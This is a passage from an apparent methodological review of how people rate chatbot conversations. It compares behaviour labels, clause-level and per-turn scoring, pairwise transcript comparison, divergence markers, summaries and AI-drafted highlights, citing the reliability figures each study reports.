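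Behaviour labels also predicted the students' own ratings of the conversations better than the outside raters' scales or comparisons did. This is useful evidence that the labels are valid, because the labels and the students' ratings came from different people. The best predictors were labels about empathy, relevance, consistency and common-sense errors.

For general quality, overall scores may still be the better buy. In the 15.2 minutes that one worker needs for behaviour labels, five workers could each give overall scores. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

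k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rating, provided the raters' errors are independent. With r at 0.29, the average of five overall quality scores has a reliability of about 0.67. Finch and colleagues themselves say that overall scales may be the most economical and robust way to measure general quality. They recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

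The per-turn scales are hardest to justify on these results. They took about seven times as long as the overall scales and weren't clearly more reliable, although they did distinguish more of the chatbots from one another.

The eight overall scales overlapped heavily, as did the ratings in which Müller and colleagues suspected a halo effect. The per-turn scales overlapped less, but this may be because workers scored each per-turn quality in a separate task and all eight overall qualities in one sitting, rather than because they judged each turn. A general impression is less likely to carry over from one score to another when a rater answers only one question about a transcript.

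### Smaller units in long summaries

Research on summaries gives stronger support for small units. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied whether summaries of about 200 words were faithful, meaning that the source document supported everything in them. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters gave each summary an overall score. In a separate task, three raters judged whether each clause was faithful, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score.

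The clause method reduced the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. For the stories it fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

Part of this improvement arises because the overall scores for biomedical summaries used a five-point scale. Converting that scale to 100 points makes each step worth 25, so if two raters choose the same score and the third is one step away, the standard deviation is about 12. The clause method allows much smaller differences between scores.

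Averaging also hides disagreements. Suppose one rater rejects clauses 3 and 8 of a 20-clause summary and another rejects clauses 5, 11 and 17. Their scores, 90 and 85, are close, but the raters disagree about all five rejected clauses.

A second result is less open to this objection. Krishna and colleagues used each kind of rating to estimate the correlation between human scores and automatic measures of quality. For the biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in that estimate averaged 0.15 with clause judgments and 0.35 with overall scores. Shrinking all the scores towards one another would not change a correlation, so the clause judgments seem to have been more informative. Both methods ranked the summarising systems the same way.

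The overall scores for the stories came from an earlier project with different raters, so the change in raters may explain some of the difference.

### Judging only some of the parts

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested what would happen if raters judged only a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries in almost the same order as scores from the full set. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order, ignoring ties. But the scores varied more between raters.

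The researchers made this comparison by discarding some of the judgments they had already collected. Because the half sample was part of the full set, the two rankings were bound to be similar. They would probably have been less similar if one group of raters had judged half the clauses and a separate group had judged all of them.

For conversations, sampling replies would work best for common faults. If an assistant is needlessly wordy in a third of its replies, a random half of them gives a fair estimate of that rate. But if only one reply out of thirty contains dangerous advice, a random half will miss it 50% of the time. Sampling may also save less time than it seems to, because raters need the earlier messages to judge a later reply and may have to read most of the transcript to rate half of it.

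### Asking for written reasons

In *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), full-time annotators rated conversations that mixed text and images. They scored four qualities for each turn and five for the whole conversation, such as whether the assistant had kept track of the context. They then wrote feedback that gave the reason for a score, described strengths and weaknesses, and suggested improvements.

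The paper reports that this raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but its results show smaller gains and cover only three of the nine qualities.

| Quality | Without written feedback | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the crucial steps of a task (whole conversation) | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Match between image and text (per turn) | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Visual quality (per turn) | 84.1% | 85.8% |

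These percentages are not corrected for chance, and the smallest gain is within the reported margins of error. The evidence supports a modest benefit from making annotators explain themselves. It does little to show whether dividing the task helps, because annotators already scored the nine qualities separately before the feedback was introduced.

The same results allow a rough comparison between judging turns and judging whole conversations. Without written feedback, agreement averaged 84.8% for the four per-turn qualities and 82.2% for the five whole-conversation qualities. The gap is small, and the two sets of questions were different.

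### One question written for each conversation

The questions in ABC-Eval are the same for every transcript. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate yes-or-no question, written by people, for each of 273 conversations. The conversations averaged five turns and about 1,200 words, and each tested whether a model would remember or apply something from earlier. In one, a user says that his girlfriend is allergic to nuts and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The question is whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts.

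A judge can answer a narrow question from the last reply alone if the person who wrote the question has already found the relevant detail. When language models judged replies using the full conversation and general criteria, they agreed with experienced human raters only 37% of the time. With specific questions, agreement rose to about 94%.

This result concerns model judges. People might benefit from such a question for the same reason, since they would no longer have to remember the allergy, but the study did not test whether two people agree more when they have one.

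Human raters passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have matched them about 77% of the time. The starting figure of 37% is far lower, which means the model judges must have accepted many replies that people rejected. The researchers also chose conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed, and used models from that group as judges. These judges may miss the same mistakes they make in their own replies, such as overlooking the allergy in a recipe.

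The improved figure is still high after correction for chance. With the questions, the model judges passed nearly the same share of replies as people did, so kappa is roughly 0.83.

Writing good questions takes work. Trained people spent an average of 74 minutes on each test example, even when they started from a machine-written conversation, although this included editing the conversation and other tasks. They knew what to ask about because the conversations contained a deliberate trap. With an ordinary transcript, someone would first have to read everything and find what could have gone wrong.

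The wording also needs checking. The paper says that "yes" always means a pass, but for the example about nuts, "yes" would mean the assistant had suggested something dangerous.

### Narrow questions can still be unreliable

A yes-or-no format does not guarantee reliable judgments. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people marked whether each reply showed behaviours that make a system seem human. They agreed 95.6% of the time on whether a reply explicitly referred to a relationship between the human and the AI, but alpha was only 0.10.

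Those two figures imply that raters marked this behaviour in about 2.5% of replies, and that when one rater marked a reply, another would have marked it only about 12% of the time. The labels might still show that the behaviour was rare, but they would be little use for finding examples of it. Labels for claims to have a physical body were more reliable, with an alpha of 0.42 despite lower raw agreement (85.2%).

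More recent work shows that agreement on such labels can be much higher. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used 49 codes for behaviour in conversations with AI companions. Before the annotators discussed their differences, alpha reached at least 0.60 for 34 of the 36 codes where it could be calculated, and exceeded 0.80 for 12. One of the two weakest codes was "compulsive return behaviour", at 0.53. Annotators may have to infer compulsion from a pattern across many messages, even though they only mark the code yes or no.

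The other 13 codes had no confirmed examples in the final data, so the study can't show whether annotators would recognise those harms, even though its list of questions covered them.

### Easier questions and missing questions

A team can raise agreement by asking easier questions. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether an assistant said hello, but their answers couldn't be used to tell whether it helped the user. High agreement is therefore a reason to prefer a question only if the answers also predict something that matters, such as whether the user achieved their goal.

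In the ABC-Eval results, the most reliable labels were not always the best predictors of how students rated their conversations. Of the nine labels for which alpha can be calculated, factual error had the highest value, at 0.65. Yet measures of how well the chatbots used knowledge were generally poor predictors of the ratings. Errors of common sense had an alpha of only 0.44 but were among the strongest predictors. A team that kept only the most reliable labels could therefore lose some that best predict ratings.

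Factual errors still matter even if they are only weakly linked to users' ratings. The students may not have noticed them. A medical assistant that invents a dosage has failed even if the user is satisfied, so user satisfaction can't be the only test of which questions to include.

Lists of narrow questions also miss problems that nobody predicted. A recipe with no nuts would pass the question about nuts even if it told the user to serve raw chicken. A rater's general impression can catch a problem like this. A rubric can get some of the same protection by ending with an open question, such as "Did anything else go seriously wrong?", and asking the rater to point to the message where it happened.

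Scores for good conversational behaviour, such as asking sensible questions and explaining things clearly, may be a poor guide to whether an agent completes its task. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use software tools while talking to a user. Rubric scores for dialogue quality and task completion rates ranked the models quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. Every agent completed less than 40% of the dialogues.

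Language models did the scoring in that study, and they agreed with people more on task success (kappa 0.68) than on five aspects of dialogue quality (weighted kappa 0.53, which counts larger disagreements more heavily). Some of the mismatch between the rankings may therefore come from noisy quality scores. Even so, anyone who wants to know whether agents finish their tasks should ask that directly.

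### From part scores to a whole

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Gong and colleagues use a model judge to give each reply fifteen marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, five for each of three qualities, and add up the marks within each quality. Krishna and colleagues likewise count every clause equally, though they acknowledge that some matter more. An average is stable because a rater's random mistakes partly cancel out. But an assistant that gives one dangerous reply scored 1 and 29 excellent replies scored 5 still averages 4.87.

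Taking the worst reply as the score for the conversation solves this problem, but rating mistakes would then make long conversations look worse than short ones, even if the assistant performed equally well in both. Suppose every reply deserves a 4, but the rater mistakenly gives 5% of them a 3. A conversation with five replies would have a 23% chance of receiving a 3, and one with thirty replies would have a 79% chance.

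Neither rule accounts for a conversation that recovers from a failed reply. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which a user asks for the Giants' score. The assistant reports on the New York football team, but the user meant the San Francisco baseball team and gets the right information after one correction. The researchers consider the conversation good as a whole despite the failed first reply, because people often need to clarify what they mean.

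Komma and colleagues tested several ways to predict whether expert raters would give a whole conversation with Amazon's voice assistant a low score. They used a model to estimate how likely each turn was to be defective, then combined these estimates using different rules. They also trained a model directly on the experts' whole-conversation ratings. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of bad conversations it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

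| Method | 714 conversations of familiar types | 105 shopping conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turns | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Last turn only | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Bad if either the average or the last turn is bad | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Average with later turns counting more | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on whole-conversation ratings | 0.81 | 0.60 |

On the familiar types, averaging found only 54% of the bad conversations. Judging by the last turn worked better there, but it found only 23% of the bad shopping conversations. A rule that suits one kind of task may therefore fail on another.

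The whole-conversation model did best on both sets, which supports the view that a conversation is more than the sum of its turns. However, it had an advantage on the familiar types because it had learned from ratings of similar conversations. The conversations were also very short, averaging between two and three exchanges overall and about five for shopping. Some of the errors may also come from using a model, rather than people, to score each turn.

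With yes-or-no criteria, the strictest rule is that a reply passes only if it meets every one. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to 452 spoken conversations, with an average of nearly four criteria each, and also measured the average share of criteria met. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met all the criteria in 54.65% of conversations, while its replies met an average of 82.54% of the criteria.

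The choice of scoring rule can also change which system ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed slightly more conversations than the text version of GPT-4o Audio Preview (26.1% against 25.4%) but met a smaller share of the criteria (65.4% against 67.6%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Requiring every criterion to pass also magnifies raters' mistakes. If a rater wrongly fails 2% of criteria, a perfect reply has about an 8% chance of failing when judged on four criteria and a 45% chance when judged on thirty. A long rubric can therefore produce unreliable verdicts even when raters agree on nearly every item.

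A project can avoid some of these problems by treating serious faults separately. It could fail any conversation with dangerous advice, once a second rater confirms the fault, and average the scores for qualities such as clarity. To weight those scores, it could collect overall ratings for a sample of conversations and calculate which part scores best predict them. But the weights would reflect the raters' priorities and also their biases, such as any tendency to give the last reply too much influence.

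## Does it help to compare two conversations and point to where they diverge?

A project can ask raters to choose the better of two conversations instead of scoring each one. Raters often find this easier because they don't need a fixed idea of what a 4 out of 5 means, and strict and lenient raters can still make the same choice. But the choice doesn't show how large the difference is or whether either conversation was good, and the rater has to read two transcripts.

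### Comparing two versions of the same text

Some of the best evidence that comparison helps comes from translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations of news in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations shown side by side, and only saying which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation all three ways. The table shows their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) about which translation in a pair was better.

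| Languages | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Differences in leniency between raters can't explain these gains. Even when raters saw one translation at a time, the researchers calculated agreement from which translation each rater scored higher, so a strict rater's low scores affected both translations equally.

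More consistent marking is a better explanation. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters treated it the same way in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A rater who marks an error in one translation but overlooks it in the other makes the second look better, even though both contain it.

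In the side-by-side tasks, raters agreed most about the shortest passages. The passages averaged 32 and 72 English words, so raters could see both versions at once, which is impossible with two long conversations. Two translations also stay parallel to the end because they follow the same original.

Evidence from chatbots is less consistent. In the ABC-Eval data, raters agreed more on overall quality when they compared conversations than when they scored them, but they agreed less on informativeness. For *AttuneBench*, participants compared replies to their own messages, and the best of 11 language models predicted 65% of their choices, where guessing would give 50%. Lubrano and colleagues found that the models predicted 77 to 83% of participants' yes-or-no answers about what they wanted from a reply. These results aren't directly comparable, because a model can do well on yes-or-no questions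 by giving the more common answer.

### Why whole conversations are harder to compare

Suppose a user asks for help with her father's birthday. One assistant suggests a restaurant, and she says her father can't manage stairs. Another assistant asks how many guests are coming, and she says twelve, including two small children. By the fifth reply, one conversation is about step-free venues and the other is about children's menus. A rater can't sensibly compare the two fifth replies because they answer different requests. If the second conversation goes better, the assistant may have asked a good question, or the user may just have mentioned something more helpful.

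One solution is to compare replies at every turn. The user sees two possible replies, chooses one, and continues from there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with human judgments, describes continuing from the chosen reply as the traditional method when people give a preference on every reply. Each comparison is fair because both replies respond to the same conversation.

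But the better reply at one turn may not lead to the better conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a sales agent whose asking price looks like a mistake on its own because it is too high, but could be part of a strategy that raises the final price. They propose comparing complete conversations that share a starting point. In their experiments with simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, training on these comparisons worked significantly better than training on single turns. They did not test how reliably people make the comparisons.

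Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches when they built the conversations for *INTERMT*. They started each set from one question and let it branch, with one to three follow-up questions per round and typically two to four replies to each. With two questions and three replies per round, one starting question would produce 7,776 conversations after five rounds, so the researchers had to discard most branches before anyone judged them. Annotators then rated individual turns, followed by whole conversations.

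### Two full transcripts side by side

ACUTE-Eval is a widely imitated way to compare whole conversations that don't share an opening. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, showed crowd workers two complete transcripts side by side. Each chatbot's messages had their own colour, and the other speaker's were grey so that workers would pay less attention to them. Workers chose a speaker in answer to one question, such as which was more interesting, and were encouraged to give a short reason. The main test used chatbots from 2018 and 2019 in conversations of roughly six to eight turns.

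The researchers first tried 13 wordings of their questions. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the more common answer. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one, the share was 86.7%. At those rates, two workers would agree about 58% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second. However, each figure comes from about 20 answers about a single pair of conversations, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers also deliberately chose an easy comparison, between a person and a weak chatbot that repeated itself.

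Comparisons did not always distinguish between systems better than scores did. For conversations about topics from Wikipedia, comparisons showed significant differences in engagingness between 8 pairs of speakers, while scores from an earlier study showed differences between 6 pairs. For casual chats between people and chatbots, scores showed differences in 5 of 9 pairs and comparisons in 3.

Comparisons showed differences in all 9 of those pairs when each chatbot talked to itself instead of a person. These self-chats are inexpensive to produce, but they can expose faults that rarely matter to users. One chatbot, from the company Hugging Face, ranked fifth of eight speakers when it talked to people but last when it talked to itself, because its self-chats quickly broke down.

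### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues, whose per-turn ratings suggested that later turns count for more, also provide the fullest comparison of rating methods. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot against three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, which gave shorter replies; a 90-million-parameter version; and a model trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned, or trained further, on dialogue. In each conversation, each side sent six messages.

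The table shows how often each method favoured the full BlenderBot when the question was which chatbot people would prefer to talk to, or which reply they preferred. For the two methods that rated one chatbot at a time, the researchers repeatedly drew random ratings of both chatbots and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher.

| Method | Who judged | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without fine-tuning |
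|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | Participants | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two conversations with people | Outside raters | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two self-chats | Outside raters | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot | Participants | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score one chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end | Participants | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method did best throughout. Whole-conversation comparisons were the most sensitive to reply length, probably because the difference is obvious when two transcripts are side by side. A plain score at the end did slightly better than any comparison at separating the large model from the small one. Per-turn comparison was by far the most sensitive to fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suggest that people easily notice when a reply to a message they have just written makes no sense.

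The gap between 93% and 70% exaggerates the advantage of per-turn comparison. The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more of the last five turns, so each verdict combines up to five choices. BlenderBot won only 82% of the individual choices. If the choices were independent, winning 82% of them would mean winning about 96% of conversations. Combining five independent whole-conversation judgments in the same way would raise 70% to about 84%.

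The raters also differed. People who compared single replies were taking part in the conversation, while people who compared whole conversations were reading what others had written. So the study can't show how much of the gap comes from comparing single replies and how much from taking part.

Per-turn comparison may also miss mistakes that span several turns, such as a chatbot contradicting itself or repeating the same joke. Because the conversation continues from the chosen reply, a chatbot that usually loses has to respond to a history written mostly by its rival. Whole-conversation comparison keeps each chatbot's mistakes together, so a rater has a chance to see these patterns.

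#### Early turns and win rates

The first replies were a poor guide to which chatbot people would favour later. Against the model with shorter replies, BlenderBot won 40% of choices on its first reply and 72% on its sixth. Against the smaller model, it won 26% on the first and 62% on the sixth. The smaller model more often answered the opening "Hi!" with a greeting, which may explain why people preferred its first reply.

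Smith and colleagues left out the first reply when calculating the per-turn results in the table, and the first two when people marked one chatbot's replies. They chose these rules to make the methods as sensitive as possible, after seeing that BlenderBot did worse early in conversations. The estimate would be fairer if they had fixed the rules in advance or tested them on new conversations.

A high win rate shows only that a method separates two systems clearly. The researchers expected the full BlenderBot to be better and treated higher win rates as a success, but they had no independent measure of quality. If raters simply like long replies, a method that makes length more visible will give a higher win rate without being more accurate. Workers who chose BlenderBot's longer replies often explained their choice with words such as "detailed" and "information", and those who chose the shorter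 ones used words such as "simple" and "direct", so both preferences may have been reasonable.

Newer systems show a similar pattern. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people judged spoken assistants in short multi-turn dialogues and chose the longer of two responses 56.5% of the time. People also answered seven to nine yes-or-no questions about each response. The two methods ranked the bottom four systems in the same order, but GPT-4o Realtime came first on the questions and fourth in the comparisons. Du and colleagues conclude that neither method reliably separates systems of similar quality, and that collecting more comparisons did little to help.

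#### Repeatability

Smith and colleagues also split the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much each result varied between blocks. The win rate for comparisons of self-chats had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the chatbots compared. The standard deviation was 8 to 11 points for individual per-turn choices and 14 to 16 for scores at the end. For per-turn comparison, it rose to between 13 and 24 points when they counted the winner of each conversation instead of each turn. This counting rule, which produced the 93%, made the results less repeatable because it turned several choices into one.

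The researchers tried mixing per-turn choices with comparisons of self-chats, at a ratio of one to five. On preference, the win rates for the three pairs were 80%, 54% and 69%. The mix was a compromise across the pairs, but it lost most of the advantage that per-turn comparison had in detecting the lack of fine-tuning.

### Showing a shared opening only once

If two conversations begin with identical messages, an interface can make them easier to compare by showing the shared opening once, across the full width of the screen, and putting the two continuations in separate columns below. Software finds the longest stretch of identical messages at the beginning and marks the first message that differs. The interface can also fold the shared opening into a single line that raters click to read, or leave it out and show only the turns after the split.

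Pointing to where two conversations diverge can save raters a lot of reading. Suppose two conversations share 20 messages and then continue for 10 more each, with 100 words per message. The two full transcripts contain 6,000 words, which take an average reader about 25 minutes. Showing the shared opening only once cuts this to 4,000 words and 17 minutes. Collapsing the opening leaves 2,000 words, or a little over 8 minutes, but only for raters who never expand it.

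After two conversations diverge, software that looks for identical text is much less useful. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) tested an interface that highlighted exact matches between several model responses. Most tasks produced few matches, and these tended to be stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note". Highlighting words that appeared in only one response helped some people skim, but such words aren't always important. Two replies can also give the same advice in different words, so an interface that points out real differences has to compare meanings.

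### Linking similar claims in two replies

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface that helps raters see where two replies differ. A language model splits each reply into short claims, such as "He has directed two short films". The interface lists each reply's claims separately, fades those that seem less relevant to the user's question, and draws lines between claims with similar meanings. Raters can also collapse the lists and read the original replies. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also describes this option as part of the design.

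In the main experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs of replies with *DxHF* and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the more helpful reply in 66.3% of cases with *DxHF* and 61.6% without it, and took 18 seconds longer on average with *DxHF*. The "more helpful" reply was the one people had preferred in a 2022 dataset, so the experiment measured agreement with earlier raters, who may have been wrong.

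The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their answers. This fits the idea that the display helps most when the choice is hard. But people reported their certainty after using each interface, so the interface itself may have affected who counted as uncertain.

A smaller experiment tried to find out which features helped. Thirty-six people made three choices with each version, or 108 choices per version.

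| Version | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Full *DxHF* | 66.7% |
| Without lines between similar claims | 65.7% |
| Without fading of less relevant claims | 63% |

These differences are tiny. Out of 108 answers, people got one fewer correct without the lines and about four fewer without the fading. They rated the full version as more useful than either of the others, but the experiment provides almost no evidence that linking claims makes their choices more accurate.

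The test also covered only single replies after one or two exchanges, and the researchers chose replies of similar length. Shi and colleagues say the design is poorly suited to judging overall coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might analyse the separate claims without ever reading the full text. This could be a bigger problem with long conversations, where a claim may depend on something the user said thirty messages earlier.

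### Showing only where two agents disagree

Research on game-playing agents has gone further by keeping only the disagreements. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, ran two agents on the same game. One agent controlled the game, and at each step the software checked what the other would have done. When their choices differed, the software let the second agent play on alone for a few steps, recorded what happened, then returned the game to the point of disagreement. It then repeated the process with the roles reversed.

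Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The software therefore ranked each disagreement by how different the situations were after a few steps. It estimated the value of each situation by adding together the two agents' own estimates, and calculated

importance = |value where the first agent ends up − value where the second agent ends up|

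It then showed the five most important disagreements as short video clips, with both agents visible at the same time.

In one experiment, 74 people judged which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Some people saw where the agents disagreed, and the others saw separate clips of each agent's most important moments. The first group identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs of agents, but they were no more confident in their answers. One of those pairs had average scores of only 55,000 and 50,000.

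The separate clips sometimes misled people. In one of them, the best agent jumped back and forth between logs, and people thought it was indecisive even though it scored about twice as much as the others. Without seeing what another agent would have done in the same place, they could not tell whether switching between logs was a mistake.

A second experiment, with 45 people and simulated cars, gave weaker results. People had to say which car gave more priority to some quality, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of cars, they did significantly better with the disagreement clips, mostly because the separate clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For one question about the other pair, they did worse with the disagreement clips, though not significantly. A few clips can mislead people even when software selects them carefully. In this case, the clips showed one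 car driving fast with an empty lane ahead, so it seemed to give distance less priority than it did.

Choosing contrasting examples may matter most when systems are close in quality. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) asked people to rank robots from examples of their behaviour. Without a search for contrasting examples, 80% of people found it easy to tell the worst robot from the middle one, but only 35% found it easy to tell the middle one from the best. When software searched for informative contrasts, about two thirds of people ranked all the robots correctly.

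These results may not carry over to conversations. Both agents in a game can start from exactly the same position, but a real user who has answered one reply can't answer another as if they had never seen the first. A simulated user can, although it may react differently from a person. The game-playing agents also came with their own estimates of how good each situation was. For a conversation, those estimates would have to come from a reward model, and its errors would affect which disagreements people saw. Amitai and Amir's two experiments didn't compare the clips with full recordings, so they don't show whether people miss anything by watching only the clips.

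### What a marker can hide

Marking the first difference may draw attention to something trivial. In Smith and colleagues' conversations, the first difference was often between two greetings, and people's choices at that point predicted their later choices poorly. Ranking the differences by their consequences, as Amitai and Amir did, would avoid this, but the marks would then depend on a model's estimate of importance and not only on where the texts differ.

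A marker may also lead raters to judge the marked reply and ignore its consequences. If one assistant answers immediately and the other asks about the user's medication, the immediate answer may look more helpful. The benefit of asking may not appear until six messages later, when the second assistant avoids a dangerous combination of drugs. A rater who decided at the marker may read those messages too quickly to notice that benefit.

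The cause of a difference can also come before the split. For example, the user might mention a medication in the shared opening, and only one of the continuations might take it into account. If the interface collapses the opening, the two continuations may look equally sensible. Raters would need to be able to see the earlier message and have a reason to look for it.

Even a rater who reads everything can't use a comparison to find faults that both conversations share. If both assistants repeat a wrong dose from the opening, the rater still picks one of them as better. Anyone who needs to know whether a conversation is safe should ask raters that as a separate question, before asking which conversation is better.

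### A trial of marked differences

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to compare diverging conversations with and without a marker at the split. A trial could use the same pairs of conversations in four displays:

- two full transcripts, without a marker
- the shared opening shown once, without a marker
- the shared opening shown once, with the first differing reply marked
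- the shared opening folded away, with the first differing reply marked

Researchers should know in advance which conversation in each pair is better, for example because they planted a serious error in the other. In some pairs, the error should be in the marked reply. In others, the marked reply should look worse but prevent a serious mistake later. In a third group, the correct choice should depend on an instruction in the shared opening. If markers make people ignore consequences, accuracy should rise in the first group and fall in the second. If folding hides important context, accuracy should fall in the third.

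Agreement between raters would be a bad measure of success on its own, because a marker could draw them all to the same misleading reply. Researchers should also record accuracy and reading time, and ask raters which message decided their choice. In some pairs, they should put the marker on an unimportant later reply to see how readily raters follow it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 350 independent judgments per display. Detecting a rise from 62% to 67%, close to the gain with *DxHF*, would take about 1,430 per display. The trial would need that many for each kind of pair, because an average over all kinds could hide a gain in one and a loss in another.

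## Do summaries, highlights and machine-made drafts help raters?

Software can also help people who judge one transcript at a time. It can replace the earlier messages with a summary, highlight passages that may contain errors, or fill in draft labels for the rater to confirm or change. These aids could save a lot of reading and point out faults that raters would otherwise miss. But raters may overlook whatever the aid leaves out and accept its mistakes.

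### A summary in place of earlier messages

Siro and colleagues, who varied how much of a film conversation raters could see, also tested three substitutes for the earlier messages. Crowd workers saw the current exchange with either a GPT-4 summary, a one-sentence GPT-4 statement of what the user wanted, or the user's own first request. Software found the request by searching the user's first three messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Three workers again judged each of the same 40 replies.

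| Shown with the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Full conversation so far | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The user's own words worked at least as well as the full conversation, while the two texts by GPT-4 improved agreement little or not at all. With only 40 replies, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The first request was unusually informative because users in this collection tend to want the same kind of film throughout. If a user changes her mind halfway through, her first request will mislead every rater in the same way, so they may agree on the wrong rating.

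The choice of aid also changed the verdict on at least 6 of the 40 replies. Raters called 60% of the replies not useful when they saw the first request, but 45% when they saw the summary. It is unclear which group was right, and Siro and colleagues caution that raters who saw the first request may sometimes have agreed on the wrong label.

The researchers accepted a summary only if it named at least two-thirds of the films in the conversation, and they replaced 15 that failed. This check can't detect when a summary omits a condition the user set or misreads the user's reaction. Workers complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions. One summary reads "the user shows interest in this recommendation", which gives the rater GPT-4's interpretation instead of the user's words.

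Siro and colleagues write that the shorter context reduced annotation time, but they give no timings. The saving must have been small, because an average reader needs only about 25 seconds to read the seven earlier messages. A summary would save far more time on a long transcript, but it would also leave out more. If a summary of a forty-turn travel booking doesn't mention that the user is in a wheelchair, a hotel with stairs at the entrance looks like a good choice to the rater.

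### Do highlights and drafts save time?

Much of the controlled evidence on highlights comes from translation, where professionals look for errors in machine-translated text much as a rater looks for faults in a transcript. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), 21 translators checked German translations in which GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors. The passages averaged 18 words. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), translators working on news revised error marks already made by a model, a colleague or themselves.

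*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports a third experiment, in which 24 translators corrected Italian or Dutch translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Some translators saw highlights over suspected errors, and others saw no highlights.

The experiment closest to rating conversations is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025). In it, 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in excerpts, averaging about 100 words, from community discussions in New York and Boston. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama.

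| Study | Task | Time with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | Marking translation errors | 52 seconds per passage, down from 58 |
| Riley and colleagues | Marking translation errors | 12% less (Chinese to English), 2% less (English to German) |
| Sarti and colleagues | Correcting translations | No consistent saving |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Labelling themes, New York | 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, up from 54 |

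Zouhar and colleagues emphasise a larger time saving, from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error. But translators with the aid had more than three times as many marks per passage, mostly because GPT-4 had supplied them. The drop in time per mark is weak evidence of greater efficiency unless the extra marks are correct.

Schroeder and colleagues asked the aided workers an extra question about each set of suggestions, which may explain some of the added time. Even without that question, the workers would have had to read the whole excerpt and then the suggestions.

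The effect of highlights can also depend on the kind of text. In Sarti and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the translators who saw highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, some up to twice as slow. The same share were faster on social media posts, some up to three times as fast. The researchers suspect that translators stopped to look up highlighted medical terms but could fix style problems quickly.

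Highlights can save more time on a long transcript because a rater can go straight to the marked passages, but most of the time saved comes from not reading the rest.

### Errors found and errors missed

Highlights can help people find serious errors. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 such errors in the translations, such as a missing negation or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60 to 63% with highlights, depending on the highlighting method. But most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

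The highlights did not help with errors that the software failed to mark. The table shows how often translators corrected the planted errors with and without one set of highlights, which came from a model trained on errors that people had marked.

| Planted errors | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Six that the model highlighted in both languages | 61% | 78% |
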